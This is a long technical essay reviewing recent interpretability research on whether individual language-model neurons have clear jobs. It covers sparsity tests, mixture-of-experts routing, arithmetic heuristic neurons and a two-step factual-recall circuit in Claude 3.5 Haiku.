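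The two accounts differ on what should happen when a network has too few neurons. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, says that Cammarata cut one layer of the image model InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained it from scratch. He chose a layer without a residual stream so that information couldn't bypass the ten neurons. All ten were interpretable, and each had a broader job than the neurons in the original layer. For example, a single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. Superposition would predict that each of the ten neurons responds to a jumble of unrelated features.

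This is fairly good evidence against superposition in that layer, but curves at neighbouring angles are among the easiest features to merge. It is less clear what a language model would merge if it had too few neurons for subjects as unrelated as tax law, the Titanic and Korean verb endings. 高 also reports Cammarata's finding that SAE features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons, although SAEs are meant to produce features that respond more narrowly.

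Recursive generalization is also hard to refute after the fact. A chain of associations can connect almost any two topics, so someone who accepts enough links could explain any mixture of topics. Watching a neuron acquire its offshoots during training is a better test, and Cammarata writes that the pattern has held everywhere he has looked. Predicting a neuron's offshoots before seeing them would be better still.

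Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends heavily on thresholds. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the period, so it has one job if only strong activations count and several related jobs if weak ones count too. The figure also depends on whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing or two. When he counted only strong activations in the sets he examined more closely, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were small. His tools also made some neurons look less coherent than they were. Many of the Titanic neuron's "unrelated" activations came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. He kept an overall number in the essay mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

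Some neurons are hard to describe as having one main job with offshoots. *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for splitting neurons into narrower subunits, gives three examples from one layer of Gemma 3 270M. One neuron responds to web styling and conversational prose, another to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and a third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. "Technical writing" might cover the second, but there is no obvious phrase for either of the others. Yet the third neuron's automated description scored highest, at 0.93, against 0.64 and 0.79 for the other two. These are only three examples, from a model less than a hundredth the size of Qwen3-32B, so they can't overturn an estimate for the larger model, but they do suggest that the share of clean neurons could vary a good deal with size.

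### Removing the weak activations

The companion paper to Cammarata's essay, by Tigges and colleagues, is more systematic. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small MLPs called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. This model also has a shared expert that processes every token.

To test sparsity, the researchers rank the neurons in each layer's chosen experts by how strongly they activate for each token. They keep the strongest, set the rest to zero, and measure how much worse the model predicts text. According to inneratom-ai's description of the settings, the test kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in a layer's chosen experts, or 7.8%. Setting the rest to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

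Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the loss started at 2, a 2.9% rise would take it to 2.058. The typical probability of the right token would then fall by between 5% and 6%, for instance from 50% to about 47%, which is a small drop given that more than nine in ten activations were discarded.

An average over all tokens is a poor measure of reasoning, however, because most tokens need hardly any. Suppose that one token in a hundred is the result of a calculation, and that removing the weak activations cuts the probability of the right result from 90% to 0.6%. The loss on those tokens rises by 5, but the average rises by only 0.05, which is 2.5% of an average loss of 2. The model could therefore lose nearly all its ability to do arithmetic and still stay within the 2.9% limit.

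Tigges and colleagues deal with reasoning separately, by restoring what they call "double-negative" activations. The term fits the case where a neuron's gate value g and its other input u are both negative, so that their product is positive. These activations are nearly always weak, because SiLU never falls below about −0.28:

- with g = 3 and u = 3, the activation is about 8.6
- with g = −3 and u = −3, the activation is about 0.43

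A rule that keeps the strongest activations will discard the second kind almost every time, even though u is just as large in both cases. The fact that reasoning had to be restored suggests that activation strength is a poor guide to what reasoning requires. This also limits what we can conclude from the 2.9%, because reasoning may depend on some weak activations even if most of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest ones, as Tigges and colleagues find.

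Other work supports the idea that the negative side of a neuron matters. Gerstner and Schütze's "again" neuron is one example, and *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* tested the effect directly. A pre-activation, which is g in a gated neuron, is the number that enters the nonlinear function. The researchers zeroed only the negative pre-activations in a small set of "Wasserstein neurons", whose pre-activations are distributed very differently from a bell curve. The model became much worse at grammar. Zeroing the negative pre-activations in many more of the other neurons left grammar largely intact, even when it did the same overall damage to the model's predictions. It did more harm than the first test to the model's other abilities.

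Small activations can therefore have a large and fairly specific effect, at least on grammar. If restoring them helps reasoning, they might carry information about the problem, or they might supply a steady background that later layers rely on. Mean ablation would help to tell these explanations apart, since it leaves a steady background in place. If the model could still reason, the weak activations would not be carrying the content of its reasoning.

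### Modes

Tigges and colleagues count a neuron's jobs by looking at the circuits it takes part in. Whenever the neuron is strongly active, they trace which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons its output affected. They group similar cases and call each group a mode. A mode can include passages on quite different subjects if the neuron does the same thing in each, and passages on one subject can belong to different modes.

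Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron, for example, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. When a neuron had more than one important mode, it had only a few. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, so they do not claim that every neuron has only one meaning.

Defining jobs by circuits, rather than by sorting passages by topic, avoids having an observer decide which topics are related. But the number of jobs still depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as one job. A loose standard would merge Colorado with tornadoes, and a strict one might separate Colorado's ski resorts from its politics. The method also starts from strong activations, so it misses jobs that a neuron does only when weakly active. If double-negative activations matter for reasoning, the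 missed jobs could be the ones most relevant to it.

### Testing the descriptions

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a description of each one. They then tested the descriptions in several ways, and three of these tests produced the paper's main results.

In the detection test, a judge model read a description of the neuron and predicted whether it would be active in a given passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Random text is an easy comparison because it seldom mentions Colorado, so the description "places in the western United States" would do nearly as well as "Colorado". Passages about Utah would be a harder test.

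The simulation test is stricter, because it asks for the neuron's activation at each token. A model reads the description and estimates the activations, and the researchers put the estimates in place of the real ones. The score is

recovery = damage undone by the estimates / damage that could be undone

where the damage is what the model suffers when the neuron is switched off. If 0.08 of the rise in loss could be undone and the estimated activations undid 0.058 of it, the recovery would be about 73%, the figure that Tigges and colleagues report. The remaining 27% includes errors of timing and strength as well as any jobs that the description left out. The test covers only the range in which the neuron is strongly active.

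Finally, a model used the descriptions to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This would be unlikely if the descriptions only summarised familiar examples. The test provides no evidence about the neurons' weaker responses, because it is designed to find the strongest ones.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that all of these results depend on the texts. People want to interpret models largely in order to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so success on familiar text isn't enough. The post suggests a simple standard, which is whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would. It also lists kinds of text to try, including nonsense, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. For the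 last of these, an experimenter could generate a random set of hidden rules, show the model a series of observations and ask for the next one.

That test is especially relevant to reasoning. A neuron for Colorado can be useful whenever Colorado comes up, but no neuron can have specialised in rules invented after training. To solve a problem with such rules, the model has to combine neurons that developed other functions during training. An accurate description of each neuron might still not explain how they work together.

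### The share falls and the number rises

All the sparsity figures in Tigges and colleagues' paper come from one model. inneratom-ai reversed the test and ran it on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense (without separate experts) and six had experts. For each model, the study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep for each token.

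Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons in all four dense families. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families, but by less.

| Dense family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise in neurons needed | Rise in parameters |
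|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold | 100-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold | 23-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold | 7-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold | 4-fold |

Whether models become "cleaner" as they grow depends on whether we measure the number of neurons needed for a prediction or their share of all neurons. The number is about twenty times as large in the largest Gemma model as in the smallest, so reading everything that contributes to a prediction takes much more work. The share is more useful for judging whether neurons specialise, because it gives the fraction of tokens on which the average neuron is needed, which is more than one in five in the largest Gemma model.

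One token in five is a lot for a neuron with a narrow job, such as one for the Titanic, which should hardly ever be needed. Perhaps some neurons are needed almost constantly and others once in a million tokens. The share may also be too high, because the test ranks neurons by activation alone. A neuron with a strong activation and a short output vector changes the residual stream very little, but the test ranks it above neurons that have more effect. Ranking neurons by effect would probably meet the same limit with fewer of them.

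The numbers also include neurons used for every part of predicting ordinary text, such as grammar, style, subject matter and punctuation. A single task can need far fewer, and Arora and colleagues found that circuits of neurons can be as sparse as circuits of SAE features. A particular piece of reasoning could therefore still use a small circuit in a model that uses 286,000 neurons per token. But a large model needs more than a few dozen neurons to make each prediction.

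inneratom-ai also corrects the figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Goodfire tested. The original test left the shared expert alone, so those neurons were always on but didn't appear in the 7.8%. Once they count, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. If all of the neurons compete in one ranking, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss. This is still a small share, but it's half as large again as the published one.

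### How routing makes neurons look selective

inneratom-ai found that neurons inside the experts of a mixture-of-experts model look unusually selective, with their strongest activations falling on few distinct tokens. They look this way only when the measurement is limited to the tokens that the router sends to that expert. For example, if a router sends one expert only computer code, a neuron in it that responds to any punctuation would appear to specialise in brackets and semicolons, because it never receives other kinds of text.

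To test how much the router's sorting contributed, inneratom-ai regrouped the same tokens in two mixture-of-experts models using k-means, a standard method for dividing data into groups of similar items. The neurons looked almost as selective within these groups as within the router's. In those two models, much of the apparent selectivity came from dividing up the tokens, and almost any sensible division would have produced it.

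However, inneratom-ai has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed. Routing also can't explain the 90% estimate, since Qwen3-32B is a dense model, and Cammarata reports roughly similar results for dense and mixture-of-experts models. A neuron in a running model receives only the tokens that its router sends, so it may have a narrow job in practice, even though the router is partly responsible for picking out its subject.

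None of this tests whether 90% of poles have one main job. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to do that.

### Judging neurons by what they add

A neuron's "job" can mean what activates it or what it does once active. Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, argue that earlier research focused too much on what activates neurons. Their best example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the Gospel writer John, and raises the score of "John" in both cases. This connection would be hard to guess from a list of topics, and an automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention it.

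The neuron has two unrelated jobs if we count by its inputs, but only one if we count by its output. The circuits that activate it may well differ between the two jobs, so Tigges and colleagues' method could assign it two modes. Researchers could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about how many jobs this neuron has.

Shone and Dunlap use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to read what a neuron adds. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here, it shows how much each part of a later state of the model changes when each part of an earlier state changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts. It shows which words a neuron's output vector tends to make more likely by the end of the network. A neuron always adds or subtracts the same vector, so one reading for each sign describes its typical effect.

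With this method, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers. This answers another old objection to neurons, that each layer might encode concepts in its own way.

Three months earlier, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), also from Anthropic, had described neurons in the usual way, as polysemantic units that each contribute to several features of a computation depending on the context. This is closer to Shone and Dunlap's position than it looks, because a neuron that only ever adds "John" still contributes to one computation about software and another about the Bible. Shone and Dunlap's result does contradict the stronger idea that a neuron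 typically adds several unrelated things to the residual stream whenever it is active, leaving other neurons to cancel the unwanted ones.

The 1% figure is only as reliable as the J-lens used to measure it. Because the lens gives its readings in words, it may miss an output that has no verbal equivalent, such as a signal that a bracket is still open or that a sum needs a carry. Such omissions matter more for reasoning than for facts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) also explain in *Circuits Updates* that very noisy readings at some positions corrupt the lens's average, and that an improved version, which discards most of them, is better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

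Practical tests give some independent support. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they output, then used their output vectors to steer open models. The vectors worked about as well as those from trained methods. If neurons' outputs were usually jumbles, steering with one should have caused many unrelated changes. As detectors of harmful text, neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. But Shone and Dunlap picked promising neurons for these tests, so the results show that useful neurons can be found and are weaker evidence about the average neuron.

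### How a fact can be distributed and still readable

Researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but Shone and Dunlap found that the model recalls the fact through several paths, each of which a person can interpret.

An invented example shows how both can be true. A model has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. Twenty neurons each raise the score of "John" by 0.5 logits, adding 10 logits in total. Some do so because the text is about the New Testament, some because it calls for an apostle, and some because the previous words suggest a man's first name. Other neurons add 6 logits to the runner-up, "Luke", so "John" leads by 4.

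Switching off one of the twenty neurons reduces the lead to 3.5, and the answer stays the same. Switching off eight produces a tie, and the model gets the answer wrong only when nine are off. Any nine have this effect, so no single neuron is necessary or sufficient. The fact is distributed by any reasonable definition. Yet a person could correctly explain how the model arrived at "John" by writing down what each of the twenty neurons adds and why.

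A fact could also be distributed so that nobody could read it from the individual neurons. Twenty neurons might each add a vector that looks like noise, but the parts unrelated to "John" would cancel out, so that only the sum pointed to "John". An experimenter might have to switch off the same number of neurons in both cases, so ablation can't distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires reading each neuron's output.

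For facts, the evidence favours a set of neurons with interpretable roles over a direction represented only by the sum of many neurons. It's less clear that this extends to reasoning. Several neurons can support "John" independently, and their contributions add up. But in a calculation, a later step needs the result of an earlier one, so it isn't enough for each neuron to push towards a plausible answer. Some part of the model has to represent the intermediate result, and a readable list of contributions to the final answer may not include it.

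Facts that a model can reach by several paths should also be hard to delete. Shone and Dunlap examined open models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Their second post reports that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and looking at neurons helped show how.

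## Arithmetic neurons that each apply a partial rule

Several neurons can each independently raise the score of "John", and their contributions add up. Llama 3 models, a family of open models from Meta, appear to do subtraction in much the same way, even though no single clue about the two numbers in 226 − 68 points to 158. The neurons involved have some of the clearest roles found in any language model, and none of them computes the answer alone.

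### Finding the neurons

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, asked whether models do arithmetic with a general procedure, like the column method taught in schools, or by remembering sums from their training text. They studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on bare problems with two numbers between 0 and 300. Llama3-8B reads each number as one token, so "226 − 68 =" is four tokens long and the answer is the fifth.

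The researchers first used activation patching on whole attention heads and MLP blocks, replacing their activations with those from a different problem, such as 21 + 17. Few heads mattered, with six being enough for subtraction. The most important heads copied the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign. The MLPs at that position, from layer 16 onwards, turned this information into an answer.

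The researchers then patched single neurons in those layers and ranked them by their average effect. Faithfulness stayed high when they kept only the top 200 neurons in each of 16 layers and fixed the other neurons in those layers at their average values. That is 3,200 neurons per operation, roughly 1.5% of the neurons in those layers. The lists for two operations have an average Jaccard index of 0.54, so they typically share about 2,200 of their 3,200 neurons.

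### Five kinds of rule

To see what a neuron responds to, Nikankin and colleagues plotted its activation for every pair of numbers. Many of the plots showed regular bands, stripes or grids, which the researchers sorted into five kinds of rule:

- a range, such as results from 150 to 180
- a remainder, such as results divisible by 8
- a digit pattern, such as a 5 in the tens place
- two identical numbers, which in subtraction favours the answer 0
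- for division only, a short list of unrelated results, such as 1, 2, 7 and 8

The first three kinds of rule can apply to the result or to either of the numbers in the problem. When a rule concerns the result, the neuron's output vector usually favours the matching answers directly. For instance, one neuron in layer 29 is active when the result of a subtraction is divisible by 8, and the numbers it favours most include 192, 384 and 288. If the rule concerns only one of the numbers in the problem, the output vector often doesn't favour any sensible set of answers, and the neuron probably supplies information that later layers use.

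### 226 − 68 by hand

A neuron can apply a rule about the result of a calculation before any part of the model has computed that result. For 226 − 68, the rough sizes of the two numbers place the answer between 150 and 180, and their last digits show that it ends in 8. This kind of information is available as early as the first layer of Llama3-8B, where Nikankin and colleagues found one neuron that is active for numbers above 100 and another for numbers ending in 8.

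The range rule in the table below belongs to a real neuron, number 12,439 in layer 24. The other three rules are illustrative, but the researchers found rules of each kind. Suppose every rule adds one logit to each answer it promotes.

| Possible answer | From 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 when divided by 3 | 5 in the tens place | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
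| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 458 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The range rule favours 31 answers, 30 of them wrong. Only 158, 168 and 178 also end in 8, and of those three only 158 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. That remainder can also be worked out without knowing the answer, because 226 leaves 1 when divided by 3 and 68 leaves 2, and 1 − 2 is −1, which is equivalent to a remainder of 2.

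Whether a rule is necessary depends on which other rules apply. Without the remainder rule, 158 still has the highest score, with three logits to two. Without "ends in 8", it ties with 152 and 155. A lead of one logit makes 158 only 2.7 times as likely as 155. But if twenty neurons followed each rule and each added 0.2 logits, the lead would be four logits, and 158 would be about 55 times as likely as the next most likely answer.

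Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics", meaning an unordered collection of rules of thumb. It lies between following a general procedure and memorising individual sums.

### Do the neurons really follow these rules?

The researchers matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one rule. For a rule that applies to 5,000 problems, for example, they took the 5,000 problems on which the neuron scored highest and required 60% of them to fit the rule. This standard is much looser for broad rules than for narrow ones. A neuron that follows no rule would match "the first number is even" on about 50% of problems, because half of all problems begin with an even number, but would match "the result ends in 8" on only about 10%.

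The share also depends on which rules are on the list. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, applied the same method to 320 addition neurons in Llama3-8B, but considered only rules about a single digit of the result. Only 66 neurons matched a rule, probably largely because the list left out range and operand rules. But a linear classifier identified each digit of the result with over 90% accuracy from the activations of all 320 neurons, so the labels missed some of the information about digits.

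Ablating neurons gives better evidence than labelling them. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off every neuron for one rule, accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and fell less on other problems. They also found that removing neurons chosen only because their rules fit a particular problem hurt performance far more than removing the same number of arithmetic neurons whose rules didn't fit. The test worked throughout the part of Pythia-6.9B's training that they examined, which makes it less likely that the model first learned another method and later dropped it.

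Making a model give a particular wrong answer is much harder than breaking its calculation. Du and colleagues tried to change the last digit of a sum. To turn 136 into 137, for example, they zeroed the 50 neurons most important for a final 6 and set the 50 most important for a final 7 to their usual values for sums ending in 7. Across all pairs of digits, this worked 81.4% of the time. The rate was 68.1% for the tens digit, and 39.0% for the hundreds digit even with 100 neurons. Success also varied widely between pairs, from 95.2% for changing a final 0 to 2 down to 29.9% for changing it to 4. The rules therefore describe the neurons' roles roughly but incompletely.

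### Symbols, words and code

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) investigated whether the same neurons are at work when a problem is written in symbols, as a word problem or as Python code, using three Llama 3 models with roughly 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. A neuron that follows a rule about numbers should follow it in all three formats. The models' accuracy gives some reason to doubt this, since Llama-3-8B got 96.9% of one set of multiplications right in code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in word problems.

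They ranked the neurons separately for each format, using problems the model had answered correctly, and then compared the lists. The overlap among all three lists was greatest at 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined as the lists grew longer. Chance alone would make the overlap rise with list length, so the peak suggests that the formats share a core set of neurons, while other neurons matter more in one format than in another.

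When the researchers kept only the shared neurons in the later layers, about 100 to 500 per layer were enough to nearly restore the full model's score on addition and subtraction. Scores on multiplication and division rose more gradually as more were kept. Removing the shared neurons made scores drop rapidly, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The researchers left attention and the earlier layers intact when they kept only the shared neurons, so each format could still have its own way of extracting the numbers and the operation.

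The score in these tests can also be high when the model's answer is wrong, because it is based on the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit of any answer. If the right answer has a logit of 19 and the model picks a wrong one with a logit of 20, the ratio is still 0.95. Nikankin and colleagues used the same ratio, so their circuits may be less accurate than their faithfulness scores suggest.

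Naganna and colleagues then looked at problems that the model solved in code or words but not in symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. For division, it corrected about 90% when the activations came from word problems, but activations from code gave less consistent results, which got worse with larger sets of neurons. Copying activations from randomly chosen neurons corrected almost no failures.

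The researchers conclude that most failures occur because the shared neurons are in the wrong state, not because the model uses different neurons. The experiment shows that these neurons can produce the right answer in symbols as well, but it is weaker evidence about why the model failed. In the successful run, the later layers already contain the answer, so copying their activations may simply copy the answer. The original error could have occurred earlier, for instance if an attention head passed on the wrong number.

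The rules carry over between formats less well than the neurons do. In Llama-3-8B, only 30.6% of shared neurons on average had exactly the same kinds of rule in all three formats, with 53.9% for addition and between 20% and 25% for the other operations. Many neurons have several rule labels, and one extra label prevents an exact match, so partial agreement was much higher, with an average Jaccard index of 0.75 between two formats. Both kinds of agreement were well above chance. But 190 of the 784 shared neurons for addition, and 344 of the 768 for division, matched none of the rules.

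### How many neurons, and what else they do

Estimates of how many neurons arithmetic needs depend heavily on the test. Zeroing Du and colleagues' 320 neurons cut accuracy on addition from 92.0% to 0.3%, whereas zeroing 320 random ones changed nothing. This shows that the 320 neurons are necessary for addition, but not that they are sufficient. In *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024), accuracy on one-digit problems fell by only 3.9% when the researchers disabled all but the top 99 neurons in the later layers. But they chose the neurons separately for each problem, so the set for all problems would be larger.

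*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) identified the smallest set, 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, or about 0.2% of that layer. Zeroing them cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. The other layers were intact, so this doesn't mean that a model can add with 28 neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) recovered 17 of the 28 with a gradient method that needs much less compute.

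These ablations measured performance on arithmetic, so they provide little evidence about what else the neurons do. *RACE* (2026) tested a wider range of abilities after suppressing 50 neurons per layer in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. It chose neurons that mattered for competition mathematics and excluded those that also ranked highly on Wikipedia text.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
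| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 50.4% | 8.8% |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 72.9% | 69.9% |
| ARC (school science) | 86.2% | 85.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.8% | 24.8% |

The damage is mostly confined to mathematics, though the GPQA score, which was not far above random guessing to begin with, fell to that level. The mathematics problems require written solutions, while the other three tests are multiple choice, so some of the neurons may matter for writing long solutions rather than for calculation.

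Comparisons of whole circuits provide similar evidence. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, traced connections between attention heads and MLP blocks in five models. The circuits for sums in numerals and in number words were similar, and both differed from the circuits for grammar. The circuit for spelling out 2 × 1 + 3 in words also differed from the one for calculating it, so the task mattered more than the notation. Each MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so these comparisons don't show whether the individual neurons were separate too.

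### Specialised, distributed or both

The best argument for calling arithmetic distributed is that the answer emerges only from the combined output of many neurons, none of which is necessary or sufficient on its own. If a neuron favours every number from 150 to 180, nearly all of those numbers are wrong answers, and nobody could tell from the neuron's label that the model can subtract. When all the neurons for one rule are removed, the model still correctly answers about two-thirds of the problems that fit that rule.

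However, each neuron's contribution is narrow and fairly predictable. Researchers can use the numbers in a problem to choose which neurons to remove, or adjust a few dozen neurons to make the model produce a particular wrong digit. That would be difficult if the neurons had no clear roles. These neurons are also a small share of the model's total, and the model reuses many of them for words and code.

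Both descriptions are correct. A large specialised population fits the evidence best, with hundreds or thousands of neurons for each operation, including smaller groups for particular digits or ranges.

The organisation of this population is less certain. Feucht and colleagues found that their 28 neurons fall into groups, each of which responds to the sum in a cycle of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, whereas "bag" suggests unrelated rules. The neurons in the group for 10, for instance, represent the last digit together, but none does so alone. A rule like "ends in 8" may therefore be an approximate description of one neuron's part in a group calculation. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) similarly suggests, from a small exploratory analysis, that rule neurons are parts of separate circuits for ones, tens and hundreds.

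The 28 neurons also work on problems other than plain sums. When asked which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. A mechanism that applies to months, weekdays and hours looks more like a general procedure than a set of memorised rules. The two could coexist, and *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) makes the same point about rules of thumb and exact calculation in general.

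Arithmetic may not be typical of reasoning, however. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited models' weights to suppress the recitation of memorised text. The edit consistently harmed arithmetic and factual recall but spared general logical reasoning. The researchers suggest that arithmetic and factual recall depend on specialised directions in the weights, while logical reasoning relies on more general mechanisms.

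## A two-step question about the capital of Texas

In both arithmetic and fact recall, many neurons can push towards the answer at the same time. The question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" seems instead to require two steps in sequence, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. However, texts often mention Dallas and Austin together, so a model might have learned to associate the two cities directly and answer without the step through Texas.

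### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the middle step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They worked with learned features instead of neurons. Their companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes how to build a "replacement model", in which a cross-layer transcoder takes the place of the MLPs. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write to several layers, and the transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features. It imitated the MLPs imperfectly, so the researchers added error terms, which nobody can interpret, to make up the difference on each prompt.

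Lindsey and colleagues traced which features led to "Austin" as the next word after "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and sorted the important ones into groups by hand. The Dallas features promoted the Texas features, while the features for "capital" promoted a group they labelled "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" features in turn promoted "say Austin". They also found a shortcut alongside this two-step route.

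A diagram of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about Haiku, so the researchers tested it on Haiku. They inhibited each group of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activations. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features, Haiku completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

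The researchers also replaced the middle step, Texas, with California. They ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas to find the California features, then went back to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento". A direct association between Dallas and Austin can't explain this, so Haiku's later layers must be able to look up the capital of whichever state these features represent. The swap doesn't show how much Haiku normally relies on this lookup rather than the direct association. Some other swaps needed a stronger intervention, especially when the replacement wasn't a US state.

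All these interventions changed whole groups of features, and a single feature can combine many neurons. The results are good evidence for a middle step, but they don't show whether any neuron represents Texas. The example was also selected from the method's successes, and the method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Measuring neurons before their outputs mix

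Arora and colleagues repeated the exercise with neurons. They point out that *Circuit Tracing* had compared its features only with neurons chosen by activation strength, not by attribution. Other studies had compared sparse features with the coordinates of the MLP's output, which aren't neurons in the usual sense.

The difference comes from the down projection, the step that combines the neurons' outputs. In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP has 14,336 neurons and 4,096 output coordinates, and every coordinate mixes contributions from all the neurons.

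Suppose one neuron signals that the subject of a sentence is plural. Its output vector has length 1 and is spread evenly over the 4,096 coordinates, so each entry is 1/64 or −1/64. A later layer reads the signal along the same direction. Before the down projection, a circuit can capture the whole signal with one unit. After the projection, each coordinate carries 1/4,096 of the signal, so capturing 90% takes 3,687 coordinates.

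Arora and colleagues found a difference of about 100 times in real circuits. A smaller ratio than in the example makes sense, because neurons in the same layer share output coordinates. The researchers hypothesise that neurons do better because of the privileged basis, and the attributions fit this hypothesis. A few neurons had much higher attributions than the rest, so a short list of them added up to a large effect. Output coordinates had fewer such outliers, and their attributions were concentrated in the last two layers.

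This factor of 100 comes from comparing two ways of measuring the same MLP. It suggests that earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse than they were, but it doesn't mean that circuits of neurons are 100 times smaller than circuits of sparse features.

### Two hundred neurons for choosing a verb

These comparisons used a grammar test on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, before any training as a chatbot. Given the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", the model had to assign a higher probability to "have" than to "has". For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers chose units using 300 pairs of sentences, with a singular subject in one sentence and a plural subject in the other, then tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs.

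About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Without them, the model had almost no preference for the right verb.

The comparison with sparse features depended on the attribution method. Neuron circuits were somewhat larger than SAE feature circuits with integrated gradients, but about the same size with RelP. Tests on two Gemma 2 models gave similar results, and in the smaller one, an SAE with 65,000 features didn't produce noticeably smaller circuits than one with 16,000. The SAE circuits also had an advantage because they could include the SAE's error term as a unit, which let them use information that none of the features captured.

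Some of the neurons have clear roles. One in layer 17 is active on plural nouns in several languages. The neurons that matter just before the verb are mostly in the last few layers, where they affect the verb's form. Other neurons have descriptions that are not obviously related to grammar, such as one about the word "Times". The connections between neurons are much less sparse than the neurons themselves. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness, which is far too many for a person to read.

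Circuits of neurons and circuits of learned features can look alike partly because some features are nearly copies of neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that in the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, such features made up 58% to 83% of all feature activations, depending on the size of the model. In the early layers of the 4-billion-parameter model, they made up almost none.

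That paper also shows that neurons and transcoder features each have advantages. Keeping only the most active neurons in each layer and training a simple linear correction for the output preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but transcoders reproduced the MLP's output more accurately. Transcoders were also much better at detecting very specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the feature that best detected it and looked at the text that activated that feature most strongly. The feature responded to the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons.

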